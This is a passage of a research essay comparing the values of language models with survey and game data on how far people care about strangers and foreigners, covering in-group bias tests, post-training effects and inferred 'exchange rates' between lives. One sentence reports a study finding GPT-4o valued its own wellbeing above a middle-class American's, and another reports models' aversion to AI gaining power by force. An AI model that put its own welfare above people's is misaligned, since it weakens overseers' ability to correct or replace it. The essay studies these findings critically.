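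The explanation works less well for the WVS questions, where the resemblance came mainly from the models' acceptance of homosexuality and casual sex and their rejection of corporal punishment and of taking benefits one is not entitled to. Harmlessness training would produce all of these answers only if the developer had a fairly liberal idea of harm.

Chinese models might also have absorbed American values by being trained on the output of American models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained its models this way. Such training would explain why Chinese models resemble American ones, but not why American models' answers resemble those of Americans. Haslett and colleagues say they can only speculate about the causes, since the training data are secret.

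None of these studies compared base models with the assistants made from them, which would be the direct way to separate these explanations. The most plausible reading is that the corpus makes Western opinions easy for a model to learn, and post-training makes one version of them the default in every language. Other influences, such as the model's tendency to give neutral answers, may add to the apparent tilt.

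### Strangers, immigrants and violence

Whether the models' Western tilt is good for people outside the West depends on which Western traits the models have learned. Atari and colleagues cite research showing that WEIRD people tend to trust strangers more, be less loyal to their local groups and be less morally parochial than most other people. A model that shared these traits would be more likely to benefit humanity than one that shared only Western opinions on topics such as divorce.

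There is little evidence on trust. Atari and colleagues analysed the trust questions separately and found a pattern similar to the overall one, but only for one model from 2023. Neither Haslett and colleagues nor Vicario and colleagues chose WVS questions about trust. Wedgwood and colleagues measured trust with 13 questions, but 12 concern institutions and only one is about people in general. The models did poorly on these questions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how trusting Indians are and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report.

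Tolerance is also a vague category in these studies. Wedgwood and colleagues' measure of it combines questions about immigration and unwelcome neighbours with questions about homosexuality. Haslett and colleagues asked nothing about foreigners, and found that the question about homosexuality contributed more than any other WVS question to the models' resemblance to Americans. Many people accept gay neighbours but want to close the border, so a tolerant answer about homosexuality doesn't guarantee a tolerant answer about immigration.

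*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) gives a more direct example about immigration. GPT-3.5 agreed that immigration strengthens cultural diversity, as did 71% of Dutch respondents but only 19% of Iraqis. It also said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of Tajiks. On these questions, people in the populations that GPT-3.5 resembled were more likely to give the kinder answer.

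The results on violence are mixed. Haslett and colleagues' models were closer to Americans in rejecting corporal punishment, but GPT-4o-mini rated political violence as more acceptable than people in most countries did. Vicario and colleagues suggest that its answers depend on how it interprets the phrase. Its rating may differ if it interprets "political violence" as a revolt against a dictator rather than the murder of a politician. Their method can't distinguish between these interpretations, and a model that rated the murder as acceptable would be much more worrying.

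Equality is one of the areas in which the models agree with both Americans and Chinese people. Removing the questions on equal treatment and equal outcomes from the moral questionnaire made the models less similar to both groups. But these questions measure whether someone favours equality in principle, and a person can want equal pay for everyone in her own country without giving much thought to anyone outside it.

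### Western values and human rights

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether models that resemble WEIRD populations less are more likely to conflict with human rights. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 human languages. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely the model matched them, then compared this ranking with rankings by wealth, democracy and the other WEIRD traits. BLOOM was the least WEIRD model overall. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.30 with the democracy ranking, compared with 0.42 for GPT-3.5.

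Three of the models then judged whether each answer to a WVS question violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with disagreements settled by majority vote. By this method, BLOOM's answers violated the declaration most often.

| Model | Answers in conflict with the Universal Declaration | Answers in conflict with the Southeast Asian declaration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
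| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights. This is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which they call the most WEIRD of the five, did about as badly as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and worse than every other model under the Southeast Asian one. It agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, that men should earn the money for the family, and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility. GPT-4 may have done better because of its later and more careful post-training, regardless of which countries its answers resembled.

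The differences are also small enough for judging errors to matter. On a survey of about 290 questions, the gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM would amount to roughly 11 answers. Zhou and colleagues checked 150 of the judges' verdicts by hand and found 91% correct. But if about 14% of answers really are violations, a judge that never reported one would be correct about 86% of the time. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM also judged their own answers.

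Some of the flagged answers describe abuses without endorsing them. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are fairly often prevented from running in elections, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, but a defender of free elections might well say the same thing. A better test would separate answers that describe an abuse from answers that approve of it.

These numbers are a poor measure of the conflict between representing every culture and respecting people's rights, but the conflict is real. A model that faithfully matched every country's opinions would have to reproduce, for example, the acceptance of wife-beating among some respondents in Tajikistan. People who want models to represent more cultures would have to decide whether to include views that deny other people's rights. A model that matched rich democracies would avoid some of these views,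 but it would also reproduce what their citizens think of people in other countries.

None of these comparisons shows that a model cares about humanity, because national surveys record people's opinions regardless of whom those people care about. Someone in Rotterdam can agree, with its restaurants in mind, that immigration makes her city more diverse, trust the strangers she meets on the tram, and still oppose spending any money on malaria in Malawi. A model that matched her survey answers perfectly would count as strongly WEIRD without having been asked about Malawi.

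## How far people care about humanity beyond their own group

A language model that faithfully copied a typical person would care most about family and friends, less about strangers in the same country, and even less about foreigners, though it would still care about them. Psychologists and economists have tested how people in dozens of countries treat these groups, and the results give only mixed support to the idea that people in rich Western countries are more impartial than everyone else. This matters because most models' survey answers resemble those of people in rich Western countries.

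### What people say they value

The annotators of *ValuesML* used a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines a value as a desirable goal that guides a person's life across many situations. Two of the ten values in an earlier version of his theory directly concern the welfare of others. Benevolence is care for people one is in frequent personal contact with. Universalism is understanding, tolerance and protection for the welfare of all people and of nature. Benevolence toward humanity, in the everyday sense, is therefore closer to Schwartz's universalism than to his benevolence.

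Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how people in 63 countries rated these values as guiding principles in their own lives. The scale ran from −1 (against the person's principles) to 7 (supremely important). People in some countries give higher ratings overall, so Schwartz and Bardi shifted each sample's ratings to the same average of about 4.

| Value | General samples, 13 countries | Students, 54 countries | American students |
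|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.58 | 4.37 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| Security | 4.38 | 3.99 | 3.86 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.54 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.82 | 4.52 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 3.43 | 3.53 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.67 |

The order of the values was similar in most places. In 83% of the samples, the ratings correlated at 0.80 or higher with the international average. Schwartz and Bardi's tentative explanation is that every society depends on cooperation within families and small groups, so adults teach children helpfulness and loyalty early and often. They suggest that people need universalism when they have to deal with outsiders, for example at school or at work, and that it can threaten a group's solidarity during a conflict with another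 group.

In the general samples, universalism is only 0.3 points behind benevolence. This is weak evidence that most people care about humanity nearly as much as about their friends, because the respondents rated each value separately and never had to choose between them. The universalism score also includes items such as "a world of beauty" and "protecting the environment", so someone who cares about nature but not about foreigners could score quite well.

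American students ranked universalism seventh among their values, behind achievement and pleasure, which is evidence against the idea that Western people are especially universalist. But they were surveyed between 1989 and 1996, and students aren't typical Americans. Black African students and teachers rated conformity highest, although the questionnaire worked badly in some of those samples.

### Generosity and how it falls with distance

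Economists try to get closer to behaviour by asking people to give money away, though the money is often hypothetical. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presented the Global Preference Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries. Interviewers asked how much people would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, or a comparable sum in local currency, and how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. The donation answer made up 63.5% of a person's altruism score, and the willingness answer made up the rest.

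The United States, Canada and Australia together scored 0.26 standard deviations above the world average for generosity. South and East Asia scored 0.13 above it, as did North Africa and the Middle East. Western Europe was about average (−0.04), while sub-Saharan Africa (−0.15) and Eastern Europe (−0.22) scored below it. Differences between countries accounted for only 12.3% of the variation between individuals, so nationality is a poor guide to how generous a person is.

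The survey didn't specify who would receive the donation, so one respondent may have pictured flood victims abroad and another her village church. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) instead measured whom people favour when they give. They surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries that contain 85% of the world's population. Each person imagined having earned $1,000 and having to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. In two of the questions, one recipient was a random stranger from the respondent's country and the other was someone closer, such as a relative, friend, neighbour, or person of the same religion or ethnic background. In another question, people divided the money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

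On average, people gave about 63% to the closer recipient. They gave relatives 22% more than they gave people of their own religion. They also clearly favoured compatriots over foreigners, although both were strangers.

Cappelen and colleagues interpret these choices with a simple model. Let a be how much someone cares about the closer recipient and b how much they care about the more distant one. If each extra dollar does less good for a recipient who already has more (strictly, if its value is logarithmic), the best share for the closer recipient is

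a / (a + b)

The average split across countries was 62.5% for the compatriot and 37.5% for the foreigner. By this formula, someone who divides the money that way gives a foreigner's welfare three-fifths as much weight as a compatriot's. Such a person favors compatriots, but far less than the imagined donor who gives generously to her own country and nothing to the rest of the world.

Few individuals also match the average. About 27% of people divided the money equally on average, while 6% always gave everything to the closer person. Most of the others gave more to the closer person but not everything. Completely impartial people are therefore a large minority, and a model trained on text by people like these would have many of them to imitate.

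People's answers differed by an average of only 0.6 percentage points between when the interviewer asked what they would do and when the interviewer asked what they thought was morally right. Many people evidently believe they ought to favour those close to them, so a model that copied people's moral judgements instead of their behaviour would be just as partial.

This measure ignores how much a person cares overall. Suppose one woman gives a friend's welfare half the weight of her own and a stranger's a quarter, while another gives them a fiftieth and a hundredth. Both would give the friend two-thirds of the money, although the first woman cares 25 times as much about each of them. Someone who cared about everyone equally, but very little, would get a perfect score for universalism. Altruism and universalism can also differ in practice, as in Sub-Saharan Africa, which scored below average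 on altruism but relatively high on universalism.

The answers were also only loosely related to helping in real life. Within a country, people who divided the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had recently helped a stranger than people who gave everything to the closer recipient. Some respondents or interviewers seem to have mixed up the two recipients, so Cappelen and colleagues reversed the answers of 6.8% of the sample. Most of their results were very similar without this correction.

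### Cooperation with compatriots and foreigners

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, tested what people do when generosity costs them something. They had 18,411 people play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do best together if they cooperate, but each does better individually by being selfish. Each player started with 10 units and could give any number of them to a partner, who received double. A player who gave g units and received a gift of h units from the partner, before doubling, ended with

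10 − g + 2h

Each player finished with 10 units if both kept everything and 20 if both gave everything. But each unit a player gave away reduced their own total by one, whatever their partner did.

Each participant made 12 decisions, each with a different partner. The partner could be from the participant's own country, from one of 16 other countries, or from an unnamed country. On average, people gave about 4 of their 10 units, and about 0.3 units more to a compatriot than to other partners. The gap was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries and in the same direction in the other three. National parochialism seems to be nearly universal, but in this game it was small, at 0.22 standard deviations.

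Giving less to foreigners need not mean that people cared less about them. Participants expected compatriots to give more, and those expectations correlated with the favouritism. Someone who cares equally about a Dane and a Brazilian may still give less to whichever of them she expects to be selfish. The gap was about the same whether or not participants thought their choices would appear online, so a wish to look good doesn't explain it.

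Romano and colleagues found very little variation between countries in this favouritism. In the study by Cappelen and colleagues, however, the average share for the more distant recipient ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. The tasks may explain much of the difference. Cappelen and colleagues had people divide money between two others and keep none of it, while participants in the study by Romano and colleagues had their own gain at stake and had to guess what their partner would do. Romano and colleagues also recruited participants through online panels. Cappelen and colleagues mostly interviewed random samples by telephone, which probably reached more people who rarely use the internet.

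In both studies, though, people within a country differed from each other much more than countries did. In the prisoner's dilemma, national parochialism varied about ten times as much between individuals in the same country as between countries. In the task with $1,000, a person's country explained 8.4% of the variation in universalism. Some of the individual variation in both studies must come from careless answers, but "the typical American" and "the typical Indian" are still rough descriptions.

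### Lost wallets and trust in strangers

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) studied people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, museums, police stations and other institutions in 355 cities in 40 countries. They told an employee they had found the wallet in the street, then left quickly. According to The Economist, each wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a shopping list and three business cards, and some also contained $13.45 in local currency.

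On average, employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money, one of the researchers told Scientific American. When the researchers raised the sum to $94.14 in three countries, the rate rose to 72%. Many academic economists and members of the public assume that people are less likely to report a wallet when it holds more money. Alain Cohn's explanation, quoted by the University of Zurich, is that people value their image of themselves as honest more than a small gain.

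The result is good evidence that people are not generally selfish toward strangers, but it doesn't show how they treat foreigners, because the business cards had a local man's name and the shopping list was in the local language. The finders were also employees at work, who may behave differently from someone alone in the street.

Reporting rates varied a lot by country, with Switzerland and Norway the highest and Peru, Morocco and China the lowest, according to Nairobi News' *People likelier to return wallets with more cash, new study shows*. Honesty may not be the only reason, because the cards gave an email address, and an employee who rarely used email at work would have found it harder to return a wallet.

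Surveys of trust have a similar problem, because respondents may have different people in mind. A standard question is whether "most people" can be trusted, but a villager may think of her neighbours and a student in London of passengers on the Underground. The social scientists Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel showed in 2011 that the range of people respondents think of, which they call the radius of trust, is narrower in Confucian countries and wider in rich ones. The unusually high trust that people in China report may therefore partly be trust in a narrower range of people.

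Cappelen and colleagues used a measure that follows this work. The WVS asks how much people trust six groups, and the measure is

average trust in family, neighbours and people one knows − average trust in people one has just met, people of another religion and foreigners

A small gap means a wide radius. Someone who trusts nobody also has a gap of zero, so the measure doesn't show how much people trust others overall.

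Countries whose people divided the $1,000 more equally also tended to have smaller gaps in trust. The correlation was −0.41, or −0.64 after adjusting for income per person. Two very different methods thus give partly similar rankings of how impartial countries are. The adjustment strengthens the correlation because richer countries tend to have smaller gaps in trust but not to divide money more equally. One possible reason is that trust depends on institutions as well as goodwill. For example, a Norwegian can trust a stranger because the police and courts work well, whether or not she cares what happens to him.

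### Are Western societies more impartial?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies are unusually fair and trusting toward strangers, and less bound to their relatives. He says that where people mostly work and trade with kin, parents benefit from raising children who are loyal to kin. In his account, the Western Church broke up extended families in medieval Europe, partly by banning marriage between cousins, and people without a clan to rely on then had to cooperate with strangers.

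In the data from Cappelen and colleagues, rich Western countries aren't more universalist than others, as they should be if this is right. Universalism had a slightly negative correlation with income per person (−0.24), which could be due to chance. Norway, the highest-ranked Western country, came seventeenth of 60, and all the countries above it, including Kenya and Ethiopia, were poorer. The Netherlands and the United States came just below Norway, while Germany and France were in the lower half.

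The data support Henrich's explanation better than his ranking of countries. Among countries with similar incomes, universalism was lower where kinship was traditionally tight (a correlation of −0.42) and where more people marry their cousins (−0.44). It was higher where more people are Christian (0.55). The theory predicts these correlations, but they don't show that kinship or the Church caused the differences. Without the adjustment for income, the correlation with traditional kinship shrinks to −0.18, which is small enough to be due to chance. Ethiopia also fits the theory badly, because its largest church is Orthodox and was never under the authority of the Western Church.

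Living under democracy may also make people more universalist. Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups that had spent different shares of their lives under democracy, and migrants from more and less democratic countries. In both comparisons, people with more experience of democracy were more universalist. This supports one part of Henrich's view, that democracy encourages impartiality. However, the result for age groups was not statistically significant without the corrections to people's answers.

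Romano and colleagues found no relationship between national parochialism and either tight kinship or historical exposure to the Western Church. But people in countries with more exposure to the Church gave more to all their partners. This suggests that the thesis better explains how well people treat strangers in general than how equally they treat compatriots and foreigners. The lost-wallet results fit this interpretation, since Switzerland and Norway did best in a test of honesty toward an apparent compatriot.

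### What a Western tilt could add

A Western tilt in the training text could still make the human a model imitates somewhat more universalist than the average person. China and India, where about a third of humanity lives, were among the three least universalist countries in the study by Cappelen and colleagues. Americans and the Dutch are therefore probably above the world average if it is weighted by population. Western Europeans also stood out for dividing money relatively equally between compatriots and foreigners, the choice most relevant to humanity as a whole.

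Moving from the average person to the average Westerner would reduce the favouritism without removing it, and the reduction would probably be small. Even Ethiopians, the most universalist population in the study, gave slightly less than half of the money to the more distant person.

The prediction also assumes that people who write online resemble their compatriots. In rich Western countries, graduates and people in big cities were more universalist than others, but in low- and middle-income countries they were less universalist. If educated city dwellers write most of the text that crawlers collect, its Western writers are slightly more universalist than their compatriots, and its writers from poorer countries are slightly less. More text from India or Egypt would then add the views of some of the less universalist people there.

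Other traits of online authors could make them more or less generous to distant people than the general population. Men gave the more distant person 2.1 percentage points less than women did, and men have been heavily overrepresented on Reddit and Wikipedia. People above their country's median age gave 1.9 points less than younger people, who may write more online. These differences are too small to change the overall conclusion. The heavy commenters on Naver News were more hostile than occasional ones, and such a difference could matter more than age or sex.

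Models' survey answers are also a poor guide to how universalist the human they imitate is. Cappelen and colleagues asked people several policy questions, including whether their government should focus on the poor at home and whether the country had too many immigrants. On a four-point scale of agreement, the estimated difference between people who would divide money equally and those who would give it all to the closer person was only 0.06 to 0.17 points. The relationship was strongest in rich Western countries and weak in poorer ones. So even if a model answers a question about immigration as a typical Dutch person would, we learn little about how it would divide money between a Dutch person and a Malawian.

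### What small-stakes games leave out

Participants in these experiments never had to give up much for a foreigner. The 10 units in the prisoner's dilemma represented 25 minutes of pay at the average local wage, and most participants played for imaginary money. Romano and colleagues randomly assigned some participants in Brazil, India and Poland to play for real money, which made no detectable difference to national parochialism. But people who are fair with such small sums may be much less fair when their job or their child's school place is at stake.

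The games also gave people no way to harm anyone, beyond declining to give them money. Romano and colleagues found that participants favoured compatriots, but found no sign that they wanted to put foreigners down. They note that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of hostility, and suggest that future experiments let players impose costs on outsiders. In the existing data, mild favouritism and a willingness to harm others can look identical. Two people might both give a foreigner $375 of the $1,000, even if only one of them would support bombing the foreigner's city in a war.

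Participants also made these choices in peacetime, about individuals who posed no threat to them, and they had little power over anyone's life. If Schwartz and Bardi are right that universalism can threaten a group's solidarity during conflict, people may care less about outsiders when outsiders are in the most danger from them.

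## How models treat their own group, outsiders and strangers

Researchers have given language models many of the tests that psychologists and economists give to people, although models have no family, country or money. Base models write about "us" and "them" with roughly the same bias as the people whose text they learned from. Assistants write less harshly about outsiders, and their preferences among countries depend heavily on how researchers ask.

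These tests measure different things, because a model may be imitating whoever wrote the text so far, predicting what other people will do, or answering as the Assistant its developers trained. Results can differ among the three, just as a playwright can write a bigot's lines and guess how he would vote without sharing his views.

### "We are" and "They are"

People tend to favour their own group even when the division is as trivial as preferring the painter Klee to Kandinsky, or the reverse. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do the same by having 56 of them write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". Base models continued from those two words. Assistants kept repeating themselves when given only the two words, so the researchers first showed them a random sentence from a web corpus to vary the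 results. The researchers discarded very short and repetitive sentences and kept about 2,000 per model.

A separate program labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Hu and colleagues then calculated two ratios, adjusted for the length of the sentences and the variety of their words:

favouritism = odds that a "We are" sentence is positive / odds that a "They are" sentence is positive

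hostility = odds that a "They are" sentence is negative / odds that a "We are" sentence is negative

A ratio of 1 means no bias. The ratios compare odds, which exaggerate differences in probability, so a ratio of 2 means less than twice as likely. For example, if 30% of the "They are" sentences are positive and the favouritism ratio is 1.93, about 45% of the "We are" sentences are positive.

When Hu and colleagues pooled the models, the ratio was 1.93 for favouritism and 2.15 for hostility. Only four of the 56 models showed no significant favouritism, and only six showed no significant hostility. The researchers also collected sentences with the same openings from four pretraining corpora, where the ratios were 1.68 and 1.69. Most models were statistically indistinguishable from this human average (44 for favouritism and 42 for hostility). The average directly measures what base models imitate,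 and they imitate it fairly accurately.

Assistants had lower ratios than base models, mostly below 2. Different prompts may explain some of this gap, since the few assistants that could handle both prompts gave mixed results. Hu and colleagues therefore also compared models of the same size with and without fine-tuning on instructions. Models with this early post-training were significantly less hostile toward outsiders, but their favouritism toward their own group was not significantly lower.

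The labels are a crude measure of how a writer feels about a group. "They are starving" counts as negative, although the writer may be raising money for them, and "They are too tight" is probably about shoes. A company that is "delighted to announce" something isn't expressing loyalty to a group. One of the "We are" sentences that counted as negative in the study is an apology for an inconvenience, apparently from customer service. These errors affect both the models' sentences and the human ones, so the comparison between them is fairly safe, but the ratios themselves are a poor measure of hostility.

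### Training on partisan tweets

Hu and colleagues also trained three families of older models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. Favouritism rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and hostility from 1.82 to 6.50. After training on Republican tweets, the smallest version of GPT-2 completed one "They are" sentence with "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

They then trained this small model seven times, once on all of a party's tweets and six times with some sentences removed. The six reduced sets left out half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. Removing half made little difference. Removing all of either kind reduced the biases more, and removing all of both brought them back to about the level of the original GPT-2 or lower and almost eliminated favouritism.

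This is better evidence of causation than the correlation Ceron and colleagues found between models' political stances and their training corpora, because here the researchers changed the text and the model changed with it. It also suggests that filtering out only half of the hostile posts may achieve little. But a model with 124 million parameters, just trained on thousands of tweets, may be much easier to influence than a large one in the middle of pretraining. The filter also removed much the same kind of sentence that the test counts, so a model that never saw an insult after "they" in training could still have learned to insult Democrats by name.

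### Conversations with real users

The bias also appears when people use assistants. Hu and colleagues searched two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for sentences with the same two openings. WildChat has over half a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million with 25 models.

| Who wrote the sentences | Favouritism | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
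| ChatGPT, in WildChat | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| Its users | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| 25 models, in LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Their users | 1.55 | 3.08 |

Users were more hostile than the models in both collections. The models' figures reflect both what developers trained them to say and what users asked for, because models will write a villain's speech or an advertisement on request. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have expanded post-training a great deal since.

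### Predicting what people do

Post-training seems to make models worse at predicting how people treat each other in repeated interactions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. In the main test, models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four families of multi-round games. Each model read the rules and the game so far, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each possible move, such as "accept" or "reject". The better model in each pair was the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did.

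| What people were doing | Human decisions | Pairs where the base model won | Pairs where the post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over how to split money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to believe a seller | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| One-off games of many types | about 93,000 | 14 | 57 |
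| Choosing between two lotteries | about 30,000 | 28 | 62 |

(In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which. The totals fall short of 120 because the researchers left out pairs that predicted very badly or gave little probability to any legal move.)

Base models won 213 of their 235 comparisons with post-trained models in the repeated games. Post-trained models won more often in the one-off games, the lotteries, and the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, before the players had any history with each other. In bargaining, they won 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

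Shapira and colleagues attribute this to what post-training rewards. Raters prefer responses that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so a post-trained model learns how people think one should behave. But people also bluff and get even. Someone who has received two insulting offers may reject a decent third one out of anger, and base models seem to have learned more about such reactions. Base models still led by 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation when the models were told to predict what a human would do, which suggests that the assistants weren't just reporting what they themselves would do. Binz and colleagues also found that post-trained models were worse at predicting participants in psychology experiments.

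The study doesn't show that assistants predict people will be kinder than they are. In the one-off games, "normative" meant close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, that means both players act selfishly. Post-trained models also won on the one-off games, by 57 to 14, and that advantage can hardly come from predicting kindness. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the predictions. If people cooperate 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in three situations and a model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is perfect even though the model badly overestimates how cooperative people are.

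The people in the repeated games were also playing against language models, usually without knowing it. All 120 pairs were open-weight models because companies don't release the base versions of their best-known assistants.

### What assistants do when they play

In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play several classic games and compared their choices with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another, and the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who receives a larger amount and can return some of it. ChatGPT's choices mostly fell within the human range. Where it differed from the average person, it tended to be more generous and cooperative.

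Mei and colleagues estimated that the model played as if to maximise the average of its own and its partner's winnings. In Romano and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where gifts are doubled, a player with that aim would give all 10 units to compatriots and foreigners alike, whereas people gave about 4.

However, Elif Akata and colleagues reported in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) that GPT-4 kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma after its partner had defected just once. An assistant that treats strangers well only until they defect once is less benevolent than its initial cooperation suggests.

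These results show how post-trained models play the games, and the models are old. A model also gives up nothing by being generous, since it can't spend the money. Because the partner was usually an unspecified stranger, the games show little about whether a model would treat a foreigner or a member of another religion differently.

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, divided a donation among five places of worship after reading which religions the local residents belonged to. People were significantly more likely than any of the models to divide it in proportion to the number of residents of each religion. In another task, they edited an email to make it more professional, and its signature quoted the Quran. People kept the quotation 46% of the time, four of the models nearly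 always did, Claude 3 did 27% of the time and Gemini 1.5 never did. When the researchers used quotations from other religions, Claude's behaviour changed starkly.

An editor who removes quotations from only some religions is treating members of those religions differently, while one who removes every religious quotation may just have a strict idea of professionalism. These habits vary between models, which suggests that they come partly from each developer's choices and not only from the human text the models share.

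### Lives in different countries

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. According to *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* (Arctotherium), a later rerun with a similar method, the original study found that GPT-4o valued Nigerians' lives at about 20 times Americans'. Next came Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians and Chinese people, then the Japanese, then several European nations. This is the opposite of what one would expect if GPT-4o had simply inherited a Western preference for Westerners.

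GPT-4o never stated any of these prices. Mazeika and colleagues inferred them in several steps. They showed the model two descriptions of the world, such as different numbers of people saved in two countries, and asked which it would prefer. It had to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Then they looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

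P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is one-half.

For each country X, they then fitted a curve to the scores for saving different numbers of people, N:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Here a_X measures how much the model's score rises with the number of people, and b_X is the score for saving one person. The exchange rate between two countries is the pair of numbers of people, one for each country, at which their scores are equal.

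This method can turn a weak preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose that a is 0.2 for both countries, that b is 0.46 higher for Japan, and that the square root in the first formula is 1. The model would then choose one Japanese person over one American 68% of the time. The exchange rate would be ten Americans for one Japanese person, because 0.2 × ln 10 is also 0.46. But this imaginary model would also choose saving ten Americans over saving one American only 68% of the time. The exchange rate depends on how strong the preference about nationality is relative to the preference for saving more people, so it can be large even when both are weak.

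Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that such scores reflect more than noise in the models' choices. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes of many kinds. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. The scores of more capable models were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data.

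But a consistent ranking of lives does not show that a model values one life as much as some number of others. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a scale with a neutral midpoint, it consistently rated lives as equal regardless of nationality. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, saying that a model may deny such preferences if asked outright and that only its pattern of choices reveals them. That is possible, since post-training teaches models to say that all lives are equal. But someone who really thought one life was worth ten others would have a strong reason to avoid the midpoint.

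The question is also ambiguous because it asks which state of the world the model would prefer, not whom it would save. A hundred dying people recovering in Nigeria might be better news than a hundred recovering in Japan, because good treatment is harder to get in Nigeria. Someone could think this without believing that Japanese lives are worth less.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, which health economists use to count years lived in good health, but it is hard to say what such a year would be for a computer program. More reassuringly, the more capable models were more averse to outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force.

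### The same question inside a task

Even if the question were clear, a model's answer could change with its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The models could reason for a few hundred words before choosing. The broad order of preferences across different subjects stayed the same, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. A shift of that size could reduce a rate of ten lives for one to about four for one just because the task changed.

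Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on six questions, including which has "better vibes", more beautiful people or a higher life expectancy. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini, based on 20.3 million comparisons, found that it favoured rich Western places. In the new study, three of the five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 from China and Mistral Small 4 from France) leaned toward the Global South on the four subjective questions. Relative to their own averages, all five models shifted toward the Global South when writing a video script and toward the Global North when they had no task.

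GPT-4o and its smaller version therefore seem to favour rich countries when asked about charm and poorer ones when asked about lives. This looks more like separate habits for separate subjects than loyalty to one group of countries. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people's moral judgements also shift with the order and wording of questions. Whether models' judgements shift more is unsettled.

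Post-trained models made all of these choices, so the results reflect what assistants learned to say more than what the average author in the corpus would choose. They are a reason to test models for unequal treatment in giving medical advice or allocating aid, but weak evidence that a model would sacrifice ten people for one.

### Values in ordinary use

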